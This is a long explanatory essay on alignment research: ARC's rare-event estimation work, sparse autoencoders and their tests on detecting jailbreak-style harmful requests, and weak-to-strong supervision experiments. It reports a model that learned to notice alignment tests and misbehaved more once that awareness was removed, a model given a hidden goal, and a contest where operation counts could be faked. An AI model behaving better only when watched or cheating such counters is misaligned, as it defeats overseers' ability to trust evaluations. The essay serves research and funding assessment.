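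Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only if three independent checks all come out positive, and each does so one time in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and sampling would need 10²⁰ runs. A developer who knows this structure can estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them, which takes about 300 million runs because the same runs can be used for all three checks. But if the checks in fact always come out positive together, the true probability is one in a million and the developer's estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion. The explanation therefore has to describe how the parts of a network depend on one another as well as how each part behaves.

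### Searching, extrapolating and starting again

ARC's researchers had worked on rare events before they stated the principle. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used small language models with one, two and four layers and asked how often a model would choose a particular word fragment as its next output. They picked fragments with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, according to about 4.3 billion runs per setting. Each method then had to estimate those probabilities with only 65,536 runs. (At the rare end, the "true" probability rests on about four sightings, so it could easily be off by half.)

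Some methods searched for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrected for sampling those inputs more often than they normally occur. Others fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to the rare case. Both kinds did better than plain sampling, and the search methods did best.

ARC still preferred to develop extrapolation, the losing approach. Training a model to lower a probability estimated by searching is essentially adversarial training, the existing practice of finding bad inputs and training on them. It fails when the bad inputs are too hard to find. For example, nobody can find an input for which a secure hash function gives a particular output, but anyone can estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) supports this concern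 about searching. It reports that searching often finds no examples of the rarest outputs, so the estimate falls to zero, and that extrapolation tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

ARC then moved to simpler networks with random weights, as Jacob Hilton explained in a talk, *Low probability estimation*. It first solved some problems that are not quite networks. One is to estimate what share of a sphere's surface lies on the positive side of every direction in a random set. The method adds one direction at a time and simplifies the running result after each step. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports that this approach roughly matches or beats sampling on the sphere problem and on counting the solutions of random logic puzzles, but still does worse than sampling on random permanents, a quantity from matrix algebra.

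### Random networks

The best result so far comes from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. The researchers gave it random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve, then tried to predict its average output without running it.

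Their algorithm starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of the network's internal values, layer by layer. It tracks means, then variances and correlations, then finer statistics called cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. In a wide random network, these departures are small, so a short list of statistics is enough. The researchers proved that for a fixed number of layers, their best algorithm needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width when the estimate must be fairly precise. The proof covers a simplified class of networks, and their experiments used a more standard one.

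The method does especially well at estimating probabilities. With about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs, it estimated events as rare as one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Sampling would need about 6 million runs to do the same. This result comes close to the one-in-a-million case, but only for random networks.

ARC described the basic algorithm in 2022, but the original version does not work well because its error doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. The researchers fixed this with two adjustments and confirmed that the method fails without them. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC says it discovered the necessary details only because its goal was to beat sampling. This is ARC's own account, but it is plausible, since someone content with a reasonable explanation would have had no reason to notice that the error was too large.

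The algorithm performs worse on deeper networks. It often takes longer to run than sampling, even when it does less arithmetic, because nobody has optimized it for hardware. Training a small network with the method worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

### Trained networks with a few hundred parameters

ARC wants to understand trained networks, and *AlgZoo* describes a collection of tiny ones that ARC built for practice. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, while the largest AI models have trillions. ARC has spent the most time on networks that take a list of numbers and identify the second largest.

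The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and compares two numbers. From the weights, the researchers worked out that it can go wrong only when the numbers are almost equal, and that it should do so about once in 13,000 tries. This is very close to the measured error rate, which would have taken tens of thousands of runs to find by sampling.

The results get worse quickly as networks gain depth or training:

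| Network | Weights | ARC's estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, 2 hidden layers, width 256 | Random | Better by a factor of around 1,000 |
| MLP, 4 hidden layers, width 256 | Random | Better by a factor of around 10 to 100 |
| MLP, 8 hidden layers, width 256 | Random | Worse once the algorithm tracks the finest statistics |
| Second-largest number, 10 parameters | Trained | Much better |
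| Second-largest number, 32 parameters | Trained | About equal |
| Second-largest number, 432 parameters | Trained | No estimate that matches sampling |

The researchers found that some units in the 432-parameter network track the largest number so far, and others track the largest number with one item left out. They used this idea to design a network by hand that gets 99% of lists right, compared with 95.3% for the trained network. But most of the trained network's 16 internal units remain unexplained, so the researchers cannot use what they know to estimate its accuracy well. Without the benchmark, a team in this position could reasonably have published the discoveries as a success.

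ARC also has a stricter standard called surprise accounting. It adds up, in bits, how many unlikely facts had to be checked for the explanation and how surprising the network's performance still is afterward. An explanation is complete if the total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training put into the network. For the 10-parameter network, the total is about 40 bits, which is plausibly low enough. ARC now concentrates on matching sampling, which it generally considers easier and more useful than a full understanding. It would still regard matching sampling on most of the larger of its tiny networks, including the one with 432 parameters, as a major research breakthrough.

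### A public contest

In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine learning contests, opened the random-network problem to the public. AIcrowd's guide to the contest, *Problem setup*, repeats ARC's description of competing with sampling as an "important and difficult milestone". Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random MLP and predicts its average outputs within a computing budget. The warm-up round used networks with eight hidden layers, the depth at which ARC's methods had started to lose to sampling. The next round, Phase 1, used 32 layers and offered $50,000. An entrant who blogs as jamesrahenry put the total prize money at more than $150,000.

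*A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, a write-up by an entrant with the username skibidi toilet (2026), gives the scoring rule. A program's score is its squared error multiplied by the fraction of the budget it uses, and lower is better. A program that samples half as much has twice the squared error, so plain sampling gets the same score at any budget, and improving on that score requires a better method.

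This contest depends much less on ARC's judgment than the 2022 prize did. A program does most of the scoring, although ARC also planned a prize for its favorite algorithmic idea. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, so the contest could produce evidence against ARC's strong expectation that the best possible algorithm avoids sampling altogether. The entry with the published scoring rule, for example, relies on cubature, which normally averages over carefully placed inputs instead of random ones. This is closer to improved sampling than to ARC's approach. If methods like it kept winning on deep networks, ARC's expectation would look less likely, though no contest can show what the best possible algorithm is.

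ARC encouraged contestants to use AI, partly to find out how much AI can help now that some of ARC's central problems have a clear score. It also warned that the program for counting arithmetic operations was easy to cheat, for instance by changing the count in memory. ARC can rule out such tricks, but it wasn't sure whether it could learn anything general from strong entries written mostly by AI.

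### The no-coincidence conjecture

Everything so far assumes that a network's behavior has an explanation. ARC believes this because of the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that if an outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. In ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman turned the principle into a conjecture precise enough to be true or false.

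The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which scramble a string of bits so that every input gives a different output. About a million (2²⁰) of the possible 30-bit strings end in ten zeros. If a circuit scrambles them thoroughly, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none does is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵, so a circuit with no such input would be an extraordinary coincidence without some reason for it. Such circuits do exist, and at least some of them have an obvious reason. For example, if a circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones.

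ARC conjectures that when a circuit has the property, there is always a reason, and that a single fast program can check it. The program takes a circuit and a short string of advice. It should accept every circuit that has the property, given the right advice, and reject 99% of random circuits whatever the advice. The 99% matters because at 100% the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists believe is false. NP = coNP would mean, roughly, that every unsolvable puzzle of a very broad kind has a short proof that it is unsolvable.

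Refuting the conjecture would give a much clearer signal than finding support for it. Neyman thinks that if the conjecture is true, it is probably impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics, although someone might still find a checking program that seems to work. ARC says a refutation might make it lose faith that networks are explainable and move to a new research direction. The conjecture could also fail merely because ARC stated it badly. Hilton has said that ARC would probably have to abandon it if the coincidence turned out to be common among random circuits.

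The conjecture appears to be open. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a 2025 follow-up by an outside researcher, proves that under a plausible extra assumption the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. This gives a skeptic more ways to try to disprove it, since a counterexample to any stronger version would mean that the original or the assumption is false.

### Do the results keep their value?

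Wu and colleagues' theorem is a good example of a capability-independent subresult, because it will stay true of wide random networks however capable AI becomes. Every network starts training with random weights, so in one sense the theorem applies to the starting point of future systems. ARC compares it to part of the first step in a proof by induction, which proves a claim for the first case and then shows that each case implies the next. Here the first case is an untrained network, and the next step would be to update the estimate each time training changes the weights.

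The first step of an induction proves almost nothing without the second, and ARC expects the second step here, following a network through training, to be much harder. If nobody ever found a way to do that, the theorem would still be true but would lose most of its importance for safety.

Wu and Hilton's 2024 experiments fit the definition less well. One of their two search methods did better on the smaller language models and the other on the larger ones. The ranking changed between one layer and four, so it would be rash to assume that it holds for a model with a hundred layers. The 432-parameter network in the AlgZoo challenge will be the same in ten years, and a method will either match sampling on it or not. But success would show much less if the method worked only because the network was tiny, for example by checking every case. ARC mostly handled the 10-parameter network that way,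 and the number of cases grows exponentially with depth.

Success on small networks may not carry over to the most capable models. Training creates relationships inside a network that the algorithm for random networks leaves out. The most capable models are transformers, which are more complicated than MLPs. Real inputs don't follow a bell curve, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of what people type into a chatbot. Cryptographers also believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If a network's workings could be hidden in its weights this way, no amount of analysis after training would be enough. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by recording structure as training creates it, so developers would have to use the method from the start.

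### What ARC says would count against it

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by one of ARC's researchers in mid-2026, describes how this work was meant to fit together. The plan is to follow a model's training, use what that reveals to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and then train the model to make that estimate small. The plan has five parts, which are at very different stages.

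| Part of the plan | State in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimators that match or beat sampling | Working for several kinds of random problem |
| Finding structure during training and turning it into advice | No nontrivial example that ARC fully understands |
| Handling real-world inputs | Very little work, but now a list of specific technical questions |
| Deciding what behavior to aim for | The most neglected part |
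| Mechanistic anomaly detection (optional) | No precise conjecture, and mostly on hold |

Speaking personally about the second part, the researcher said that good toy examples would be a big win and that continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag". This is the most useful sentence in the account for a funder, because it shows where in the plan a lack of progress should count most. More success with random networks would not make up for that failure.

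Anomaly detection was the main purpose of the research in 2023 but is now optional. The researcher could not say how it would work and suspected that nobody else at ARC could either. Estimating catastrophes also requires a detector that a clever model cannot fool. ARC has a plan for building one but has concentrated on the estimation. The goal became easier to measure partly because ARC set aside the parts it could not yet state precisely. This order of work is sensible, but a perfect score on the sampling test would leave those parts undone.

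Christiano has since returned to ARC as executive director, while Hilton has stayed as vice president of research. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI can do the work better than its researchers. He is fairly confident that explanations of networks exist, but less than 50% confident that finding one is not much harder than training the network. Overall, he expects ARC's next few years of work to cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

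Christiano's 10% is the same figure that Daniel Dewey, the Open Philanthropy program officer, gave for MIRI's theory in 2017, though Dewey was a skeptical outsider and Christiano runs the program. Christiano's forecast about failure is more unusual. He thinks that if the bet is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, because the bet is now specific. MIRI's donors never had such a forecast to hold the group to. The forecast would be easier to use if ARC also said which result it expects by then. The 432-parameter network is an obvious candidate, but ARC set no deadline for that challenge.

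## Sparse autoencoders: from toy models to practical tests

ARC uses random sampling as a simple baseline and can check whether its methods beat that baseline on each network. Sparse autoencoders, another tool for interpreting neural networks, became far more popular in 2023 and 2024, but researchers mostly did not compare them carefully with simple alternatives until 2025. In most of those comparisons, the simple alternatives did at least as well.

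### More features than neurons

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing from the numbers inside it, partly in the hope of detecting AI systems that mislead people.

A neuron is a unit that outputs one number. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curved edge in a picture or a mention of Martin Luther King in a sentence. If each neuron represented one feature, researchers could interpret a network by labeling its neurons. Some neurons in image-recognition networks do represent a single feature, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models, where many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

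The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A layer of 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles, but it has room for vastly more that are almost at right angles, and a network can give each feature one of these. The drawback is interference, because the presence of one feature then looks like a faint trace of many others. Interference is low if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent, because few are then present at once.

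### The 2022 toy model

Researchers had suspected superposition for years. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out to show it happening in the simplest network they could. Most of them worked at Anthropic. Their input x is a list of n made-up features. Each feature is 0 with some fixed probability, its sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a shorter list h of m numbers, then tries to recover the original:

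h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to make x′ as close as possible to x, and errors on important features count for more.

The smallest case has two features and a single number to store them in. Suppose each feature is independently absent 90% of the time. The network could keep the first feature and drop the second, which causes an error whenever the second is present, or 10% of the time. Or it could store the first feature minus the second, reading a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second. It then recovers both correctly unless both are present, which happens 1% of the time. For example, strengths of 0.8 and 0.5 are stored as 0.3, and the network recovers 0.3 and 0. The average squared error is about a tenth of what it would be if the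 network dropped a feature. But if both features are always present, storing the difference gains nothing.

Training produced the same solutions. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data stored only the two most important features. A network trained at 80% sparsity stored four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and one trained at 90% stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The arrangement changed abruptly in both the experiments and the calculations.

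Elhage and colleagues also showed that networks can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. They trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Computing each absolute value exactly takes two neurons, so 40 neurons are enough for only 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the network approximated the absolute values of more features than it had neurons.

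This was good evidence for a narrow claim. The researchers had put the features in themselves, so they knew what the network was supposed to store, and superposition was the "ground truth" of the model rather than one interpretation among several. Nobody has a known set of features like that for a real language model. The paper suggested that real networks noisily imitate much larger, sparser ones, but it called what would generalize to real networks "very unclear" and said there was a good chance that the neat geometric shapes were partly an artifact of the toy model.

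The paper also explained why superposition matters for safety. Researchers who could list every feature in a network might be able to say that it contains no machinery for, say, deliberate deception, including kinds nobody had thought to test for. Superposition prevents this because individual neurons don't correspond to single features. The paper proposed building networks without superposition, finding the directions that features use in an ordinary network after training, or combining the two. The second approach doesn't harm the network's performance but, according to the paper, would probably be a huge engineering problem.

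### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that researchers train to carry out the second approach. Google DeepMind, for example, trained one on its open model Gemma 2 9B.

1. The researchers run a large amount of text through Gemma and record the 3,584 numbers at one layer for every word fragment.
2. The autoencoder turns each set of 3,584 numbers into about 131,000 new ones, called latents. It computes each latent as a weighted sum and sets it to zero unless the sum is large enough, so nearly all of the latents are zero.
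3. Every latent has its own direction in the original space. The autoencoder multiplies each direction by the latent's strength and adds up the results, to reconstruct the 3,584 numbers.
4. Training lowers the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many latents.
5. People, or another language model, look at the text that activates a latent most strongly and try to say what it stands for.

The penalty is there because 131,000 latents could easily reproduce 3,584 numbers in meaningless ways. Researchers hope that an autoencoder limited to a few dozen latents at a time will do best by learning the features the model itself uses, but this isn't guaranteed.

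### From one layer to a production model

In October 2023 Anthropic reported training an autoencoder on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. The autoencoder produced more than 4,000 latents that seemed to represent separate things, such as DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Human raters found the latents much easier to understand than the neurons. This was an advance on the toy model because nobody had put these features in by hand.

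In May 2024 Anthropic did the same with a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using up to 34 million latents. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers forced it far above its normal range, the model described itself as the bridge. Other latents seemed to respond to flattery, deception or security holes in code. The method now worked on a large model as well as a tiny one, and whether it would scale had been one of the main worries in the 2022 paper.

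Researchers judged this work mainly by three measures. The first is reconstruction error, the difference between the original numbers and the autoencoder's version. Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the original numbers. The second is sparsity, the average number of latents active at once, which was under 300 for the same autoencoders. The third is readability, or how well a short description predicts when a latent will be active. People can judge this, or a language model can write the description and then use it to predict the latent's activity on new text.

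The first two measures trade off against each other, so a new design counts as an improvement if it reconstructs better at the same sparsity. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reported such an improvement. The usual sparsity penalty made active latents weaker than they should be, and the gated design fixed this by determining which latents are active separately from how strongly they activate. The researchers worked at Google DeepMind, whose interpretability team had made scaling up sparse autoencoders and doing basic science on them its two main goals.

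### Detecting harmful requests

By 2025 the team wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders were worth so much effort. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if the method was ever going to help with ambitious goals, it should already make something new possible. They looked for a task that seemed to suit the method and that would matter to people with no interest in interpretability, and chose detecting harmful user requests.

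The training set contained 4,046 requests. Some harmful requests used jailbreaks, tricks such as role-play that people use to get past a model's safeguards. Some harmless requests looked harmful because they contained dangerous-sounding text, but they asked only how many words it had. The important test used 3,850 different examples, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data. A detector that had learned superficial patterns would do badly on these.

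The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number at one layer of the model by a weight learned from the labeled examples, adds up the results and classifies the request as harmful if the total is high. The team expected a detector built from a few readable latents to do better than the probe on the new jailbreaks, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

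They measured success by the chance that a detector gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | On the kinds of request it trained on | On new jailbreaks and disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One latent | Much worse than the probe | Much worse than the probe in general |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the probe |
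| Linear probe using only the autoencoder's reconstruction | Within 0.002 of the first probe | 0.048 below the first probe |

Contrary to the prediction, the dense probe transferred better than the readable one. The last row may be more worrying. Its probe was trained the same way as the first, but it used the autoencoder's reconstruction of Gemma's internal numbers instead of the originals. The reconstruction had lost some of the information that mattered, so the probe scored about 0.95 on new jailbreaks, compared with 0.999 for the first. This means it put about 1 pair in 20 in the wrong order instead of 1 in 1,000.

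When the team suspected that its autoencoders hadn't seen enough chat data, it trained them further on real conversations, but this closed only about half the gap. The team also reported one success. Early on, a latent for question marks was one of the best detectors, which revealed that only the harmless examples included questions. The team then cleaned up the data, which helped the linear probe as well, so the final comparison slightly understates what the autoencoders contributed.

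Smith and colleagues called their results "disheartening" but did not think they were enough to justify changing direction. A single failure might only mean that the task was a poor fit. But other groups had similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes under difficult conditions, such as scarce or mislabeled data, and found no consistent advantage for sparse autoencoders. Simple methods also matched them at finding flaws in datasets. Other researchers found that sparse autoencoders did poorly at making models forget things and at steering their behavior. Anthropic, however, had found that they had a slight advantage in detecting dangerous biology requests.

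DeepMind's team gave lower priority to research on improving sparse autoencoders and guessed that the field had invested too much in them. It kept them as a tool, mainly for exploring puzzling behavior.

### Were the milestones evidence of usefulness?

The milestones of 2023 and 2024 were progress toward the program's own goal. Before them, nobody knew whether sparse autoencoders would work outside toy models or in a model of commercial size. But they provided little evidence on the relevance question, because a method that was never going to beat a linear probe could have reached all of them.

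The measures were also easier to satisfy than they looked. Smith and colleagues describe a deliberately bad autoencoder. Suppose it has 100,000 latents. About 96,000 of them each respond to one particular pair of words, so they are easy to describe. The other 4,000 are unreadable and do all the reconstruction. The autoencoder would be about 96% readable on average, but someone who read all the descriptions would learn almost nothing about the model. The team recommends giving more weight to latents that are active more often, which would lower this autoencoder's score.

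Reconstruction error has a different problem. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) says that nobody knew what a lower but nonzero error meant, or how low it had to be for any given purpose. The team thought it had learned little about its main question in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper, although the scores kept improving.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its data well while learning the wrong features. It tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them accounted for about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The 2022 toy model made this sort of check possible, and it needs no better AI than researchers had in 2023, so a team could have set it as a milestone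 before scaling up.

The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration was stronger evidence than readability alone, because changing the latent changed what the model said. But it lacked a baseline, such as steering the model by adding the difference between its internal activations on two contrasting prompts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* lists a few earlier cases where sparse autoencoders had helped with a practical task, such as removing bias from a classifier, but notes that each looked at a single example and that the baselines varied in rigor. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers, who had wanted the method to win, write that they were "initially tricked by promising results" several times, until they tried harder to find a strong baseline and the improvement vanished.

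A defender of sparse autoencoders could object that detecting harmful requests was the wrong test. A linear probe needs labeled examples, so it can find only what someone already knows to look for, whereas the goal of the 2022 paper was to find things nobody had thought of. DeepMind's team largely agrees. It now thinks sparse autoencoders are powerful for discovery, but that researchers who know what they are looking for should build a dataset instead. For instance, sparse autoencoders have helped researchers discover that a model had been given a hidden goal, though the team notes that some of those successes amounted to a clever search of the training documents.

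But the loss of information is also a problem for the 2022 hope. To conclude that a network contains no machinery for deception, researchers need a complete list of its features. An autoencoder that leaves out a third of the variation can't supply one, and DeepMind's team sees no sign that the error is going away. Larger autoencoders keep recovering concepts that smaller ones left in the error.

### Proxy tasks

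Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. By 2025, according to interviewer Robert Wiblin, he thought the most ambitious version of that hope was "probably dead". The December 2025 essay describes what his team does instead.

A project should begin with a goal that would clearly help with advanced AI, which the team calls a North Star. It also needs a proxy task, which measures progress toward that goal on today's models. A proxy task is good if succeeding at it would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the goal. They should try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only when those fail. Researchers who are following their curiosity should set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that would confirm what they found.

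Google DeepMind's main example comes from Anthropic. In Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehavior fell to 0%, but only because the model had become good at noticing tests. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although in 2024 the Google DeepMind team would have expected them to help with exactly this problem.

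The essay concedes that proxy tasks can mislead. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would pass a bad test but miss real deception. One commenter also thought today's models were poor stand-ins for future ones, because some ways of extracting secrets work only on models that aren't guarding against them, and future models probably will be.

### The case for full understanding

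Four days after DeepMind's essay, Gao (2025) argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should still try to understand networks fully. Leo Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity. He compares practical methods to debugging by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can suddenly reveal that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. He also thinks that people who know why a method works are more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters because future AI systems will probably be very different from today's.

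Gao agrees that research needs feedback, but he thinks ambitious work already has it. For example, researchers can write explanations of a network's features, replace the features' real activity with the activity the explanations predict, and see whether the network still works. On the strongest such measures, every existing method scores exactly zero. Gao takes this to mean there is plenty of room to improve. But researchers can't use a measure stuck at zero to tell a program that is halfway to its goal from one that is making no progress, so in practice he has to rely on weaker measures.

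In 2022, researchers explained how a model completes one simple kind of sentence using more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. Gao's group can now explain behavior of similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller parts. The group trains new models designed to be easy to read, which is closer to the first approach in "Toy Models of Superposition" than to sparse autoencoders. Gao expects that the techniques could be extended to existing models, but this is a guess.

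A critic replied that full understanding is impossible, because an AI system absorbs more of the world's detail than any person can hold. If the goal is only to make explanations more reliable, the critic couldn't see what was still ambitious about it. The critic seems right about full understanding, but Gao's argument doesn't require it. A partial explanation of why a method works can still help people see when it is about to fail.

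### Would Darwin have passed?

Others objected to the demand for practical results. In a separate discussion, one researcher argued that if theories were judged by their practical use, Darwin would have earned no credit until somebody used his ideas to breed better crops, and relativity would have counted as unproductive until the atomic bomb. A commenter on DeepMind's essay argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years.

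The objection works against a test of usefulness but less well against what DeepMind's team proposed, because a proxy task can be any prediction that follows from a hypothesis and could turn out false. Relativity led to predictions of this kind. Darwin made one in 1862, when he examined an orchid from Madagascar that keeps its nectar at the bottom of a very long tube and predicted that there must be a moth with a tongue 10 or 11 inches long. Zoologists described such a moth in 1903.

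Darwin would therefore have passed the test, but 41 years later. The proposal's time limits are its vulnerable part, since the team wants work to pay off within about ten years and aims to see early evidence that an approach works within two weeks. The team accepts that undirected curiosity may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some of the field should pursue it, though its members disagree about how much. They argue that researchers already do too much of such work because they enjoy it, and that a deadline is only a reason to reconsider whether to continue.

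*In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), by the academic interpretability researcher David Bau, uses Galileo to make the historical case for curiosity. In 1609 Galileo improved the spyglass and showed Venice's senators that they could see ships hours earlier than before, and they doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, which had no such practical use. Bau first wrote that curiosity alone moved him, but a reader objected that Galileo had been trying to settle an important question, whether the Earth goes around the Sun. Bau agreed and revised the story. The revised version is less of a problem for DeepMind's team, because Galileo had a hypothesis, an observation that could bear on it and, within months, an answer.

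Sparse autoencoders are a harder case for a funder than any of these. But their developers did have predictions they could have tested early, such as that readable detectors would hold up better on new jailbreaks. Testing this sooner would not have required giving up on understanding networks.

### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

Sparse autoencoders are still in use. Although DeepMind has lowered the priority of research on them, it released a new collection for its open models in December 2025, the same month as its essay. Researchers who build on the method have become more careful about what they claim. Oxford's *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) says that not all latents correspond to features that people can understand and act on, and suggests that researchers might have to reconsider the basic units or question models in ordinary language instead.

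Theorists have kept working on superposition itself. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied what superposition does to the connections between features. They think interference is a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, though Anthropic can now trace why a model gave a particular answer. *Emergent phases of superposition* (September 2026) still uses the two equations of the 2022 model, and distinguishes networks that represent every feature from those that represent only some.

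Korznikov and colleagues' test on artificial data is probably the clearest target for anyone who still hopes to make sparse autoencoders work. The true features are known, so the test can measure how many of them a new design recovers, and readable labels don't affect the score. A design that recovered most of them would still have to beat a linear probe, or find something in a real model that a probe could not.

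## Weak-to-strong generalization: a present-day stand-in for a future problem

One of the central problems in alignment is how people could supervise AI that is more capable than they are. Researchers can't check proposed solutions against known answers, as they can when they test a sparse autoencoder on artificial data whose features they know.

If a future system writes a million lines of complicated code, for example, its developers may be unable to tell whether the code is safe to run. They would have to train the system on tasks that people can judge and hope it behaves as well on the rest.

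Nobody can yet directly test whether people can supervise AI that is more capable than they are. AI does not outperform people across the board, and if it did, people might not be able to supply the correct answers needed to grade the experiment. The areas where AI already beats most experts don't help much. In mathematics, for example, a computer can check a proof, so people can supervise the work without being able to do it. Researchers have therefore looked for experiments they can run now, in which a weaker supervisor oversees a stronger AI system and the researchers know the right answers.

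### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy proposed an experiment called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task that a model could do better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the result. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model without asking a doctor or opening a medical book.

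At Anthropic, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants could only chat with the model while answering multiple-choice exam questions that often required specialist knowledge. People alone got 57% right, and so did the model. With the best automatic way of questioning it, the model got 66%. People working with the model got 75%, compared with an estimated 90% for experts. In a second task, people had five minutes to answer a question about a 5,000-word story, and using the model raised their accuracy from 49% to 77%.

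These results are encouraging, but the participants learned the correct answer after each question, which people supervising a superhuman system would not. When the group's combined answer to an exam question was as confident as the scale allowed, it was still wrong about one time in five. Bowman and colleagues also left out the best participant in each of the two groups of five, because those two people beat the model without its help. The design requires participants who know less than the model, but leaving people out makes it harder to notice cases where the model doesn't help.

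A critic of Cotra's proposal gave an 80% chance that nobody would solve the sandwiching problem in a general way without major conceptual progress. The critic compared the problem to the one facing a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve but not the law, and who works with a lawyer who knows the law but not the business. People have faced this problem for centuries, yet the critic would still expect a business owner who knows the law to write a much better contract. Another participant replied that few people had worked on the problem for AI, so nobody knew how hard it was.

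### Small models as teachers

Experiments with people are slow. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI replaced the people with a small language model. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They trained a much larger model on those labels. To measure how well the larger model could do the task, they also trained a copy of it on correct answers, and they called the copy's performance the ceiling.

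The larger model, or student, could simply learn to copy its teacher's mistakes. But it already knows a great deal from its earlier training on text, so the labels might only need to show it which task to do. It could then end up better than its teacher, which Burns and colleagues call weak-to-strong generalization. Their score for it is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

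Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student gets 81% and the ceiling is 90%. Then

PGR = (81 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 21 / 30 = 0.7.

A student no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. Because the score is a ratio, it becomes unreliable when the teacher is close to the ceiling. With a teacher at 86% and a ceiling at 90%, one percentage point gained by chance adds 0.25 to the score.

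Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The results depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on topics such as ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised the typical result from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student |
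| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest teachers, but sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | Training a chain of models, each a little larger than the last |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training the student on the conversations without the preferences, which added 10 to 20 points |

The confidence method lets the student give a different answer from the label when it has high confidence that the label is wrong. It worked best where the gap between the models was largest, which is a good sign for supervising superhuman systems. But it made some results worse, and no method helped on every task.

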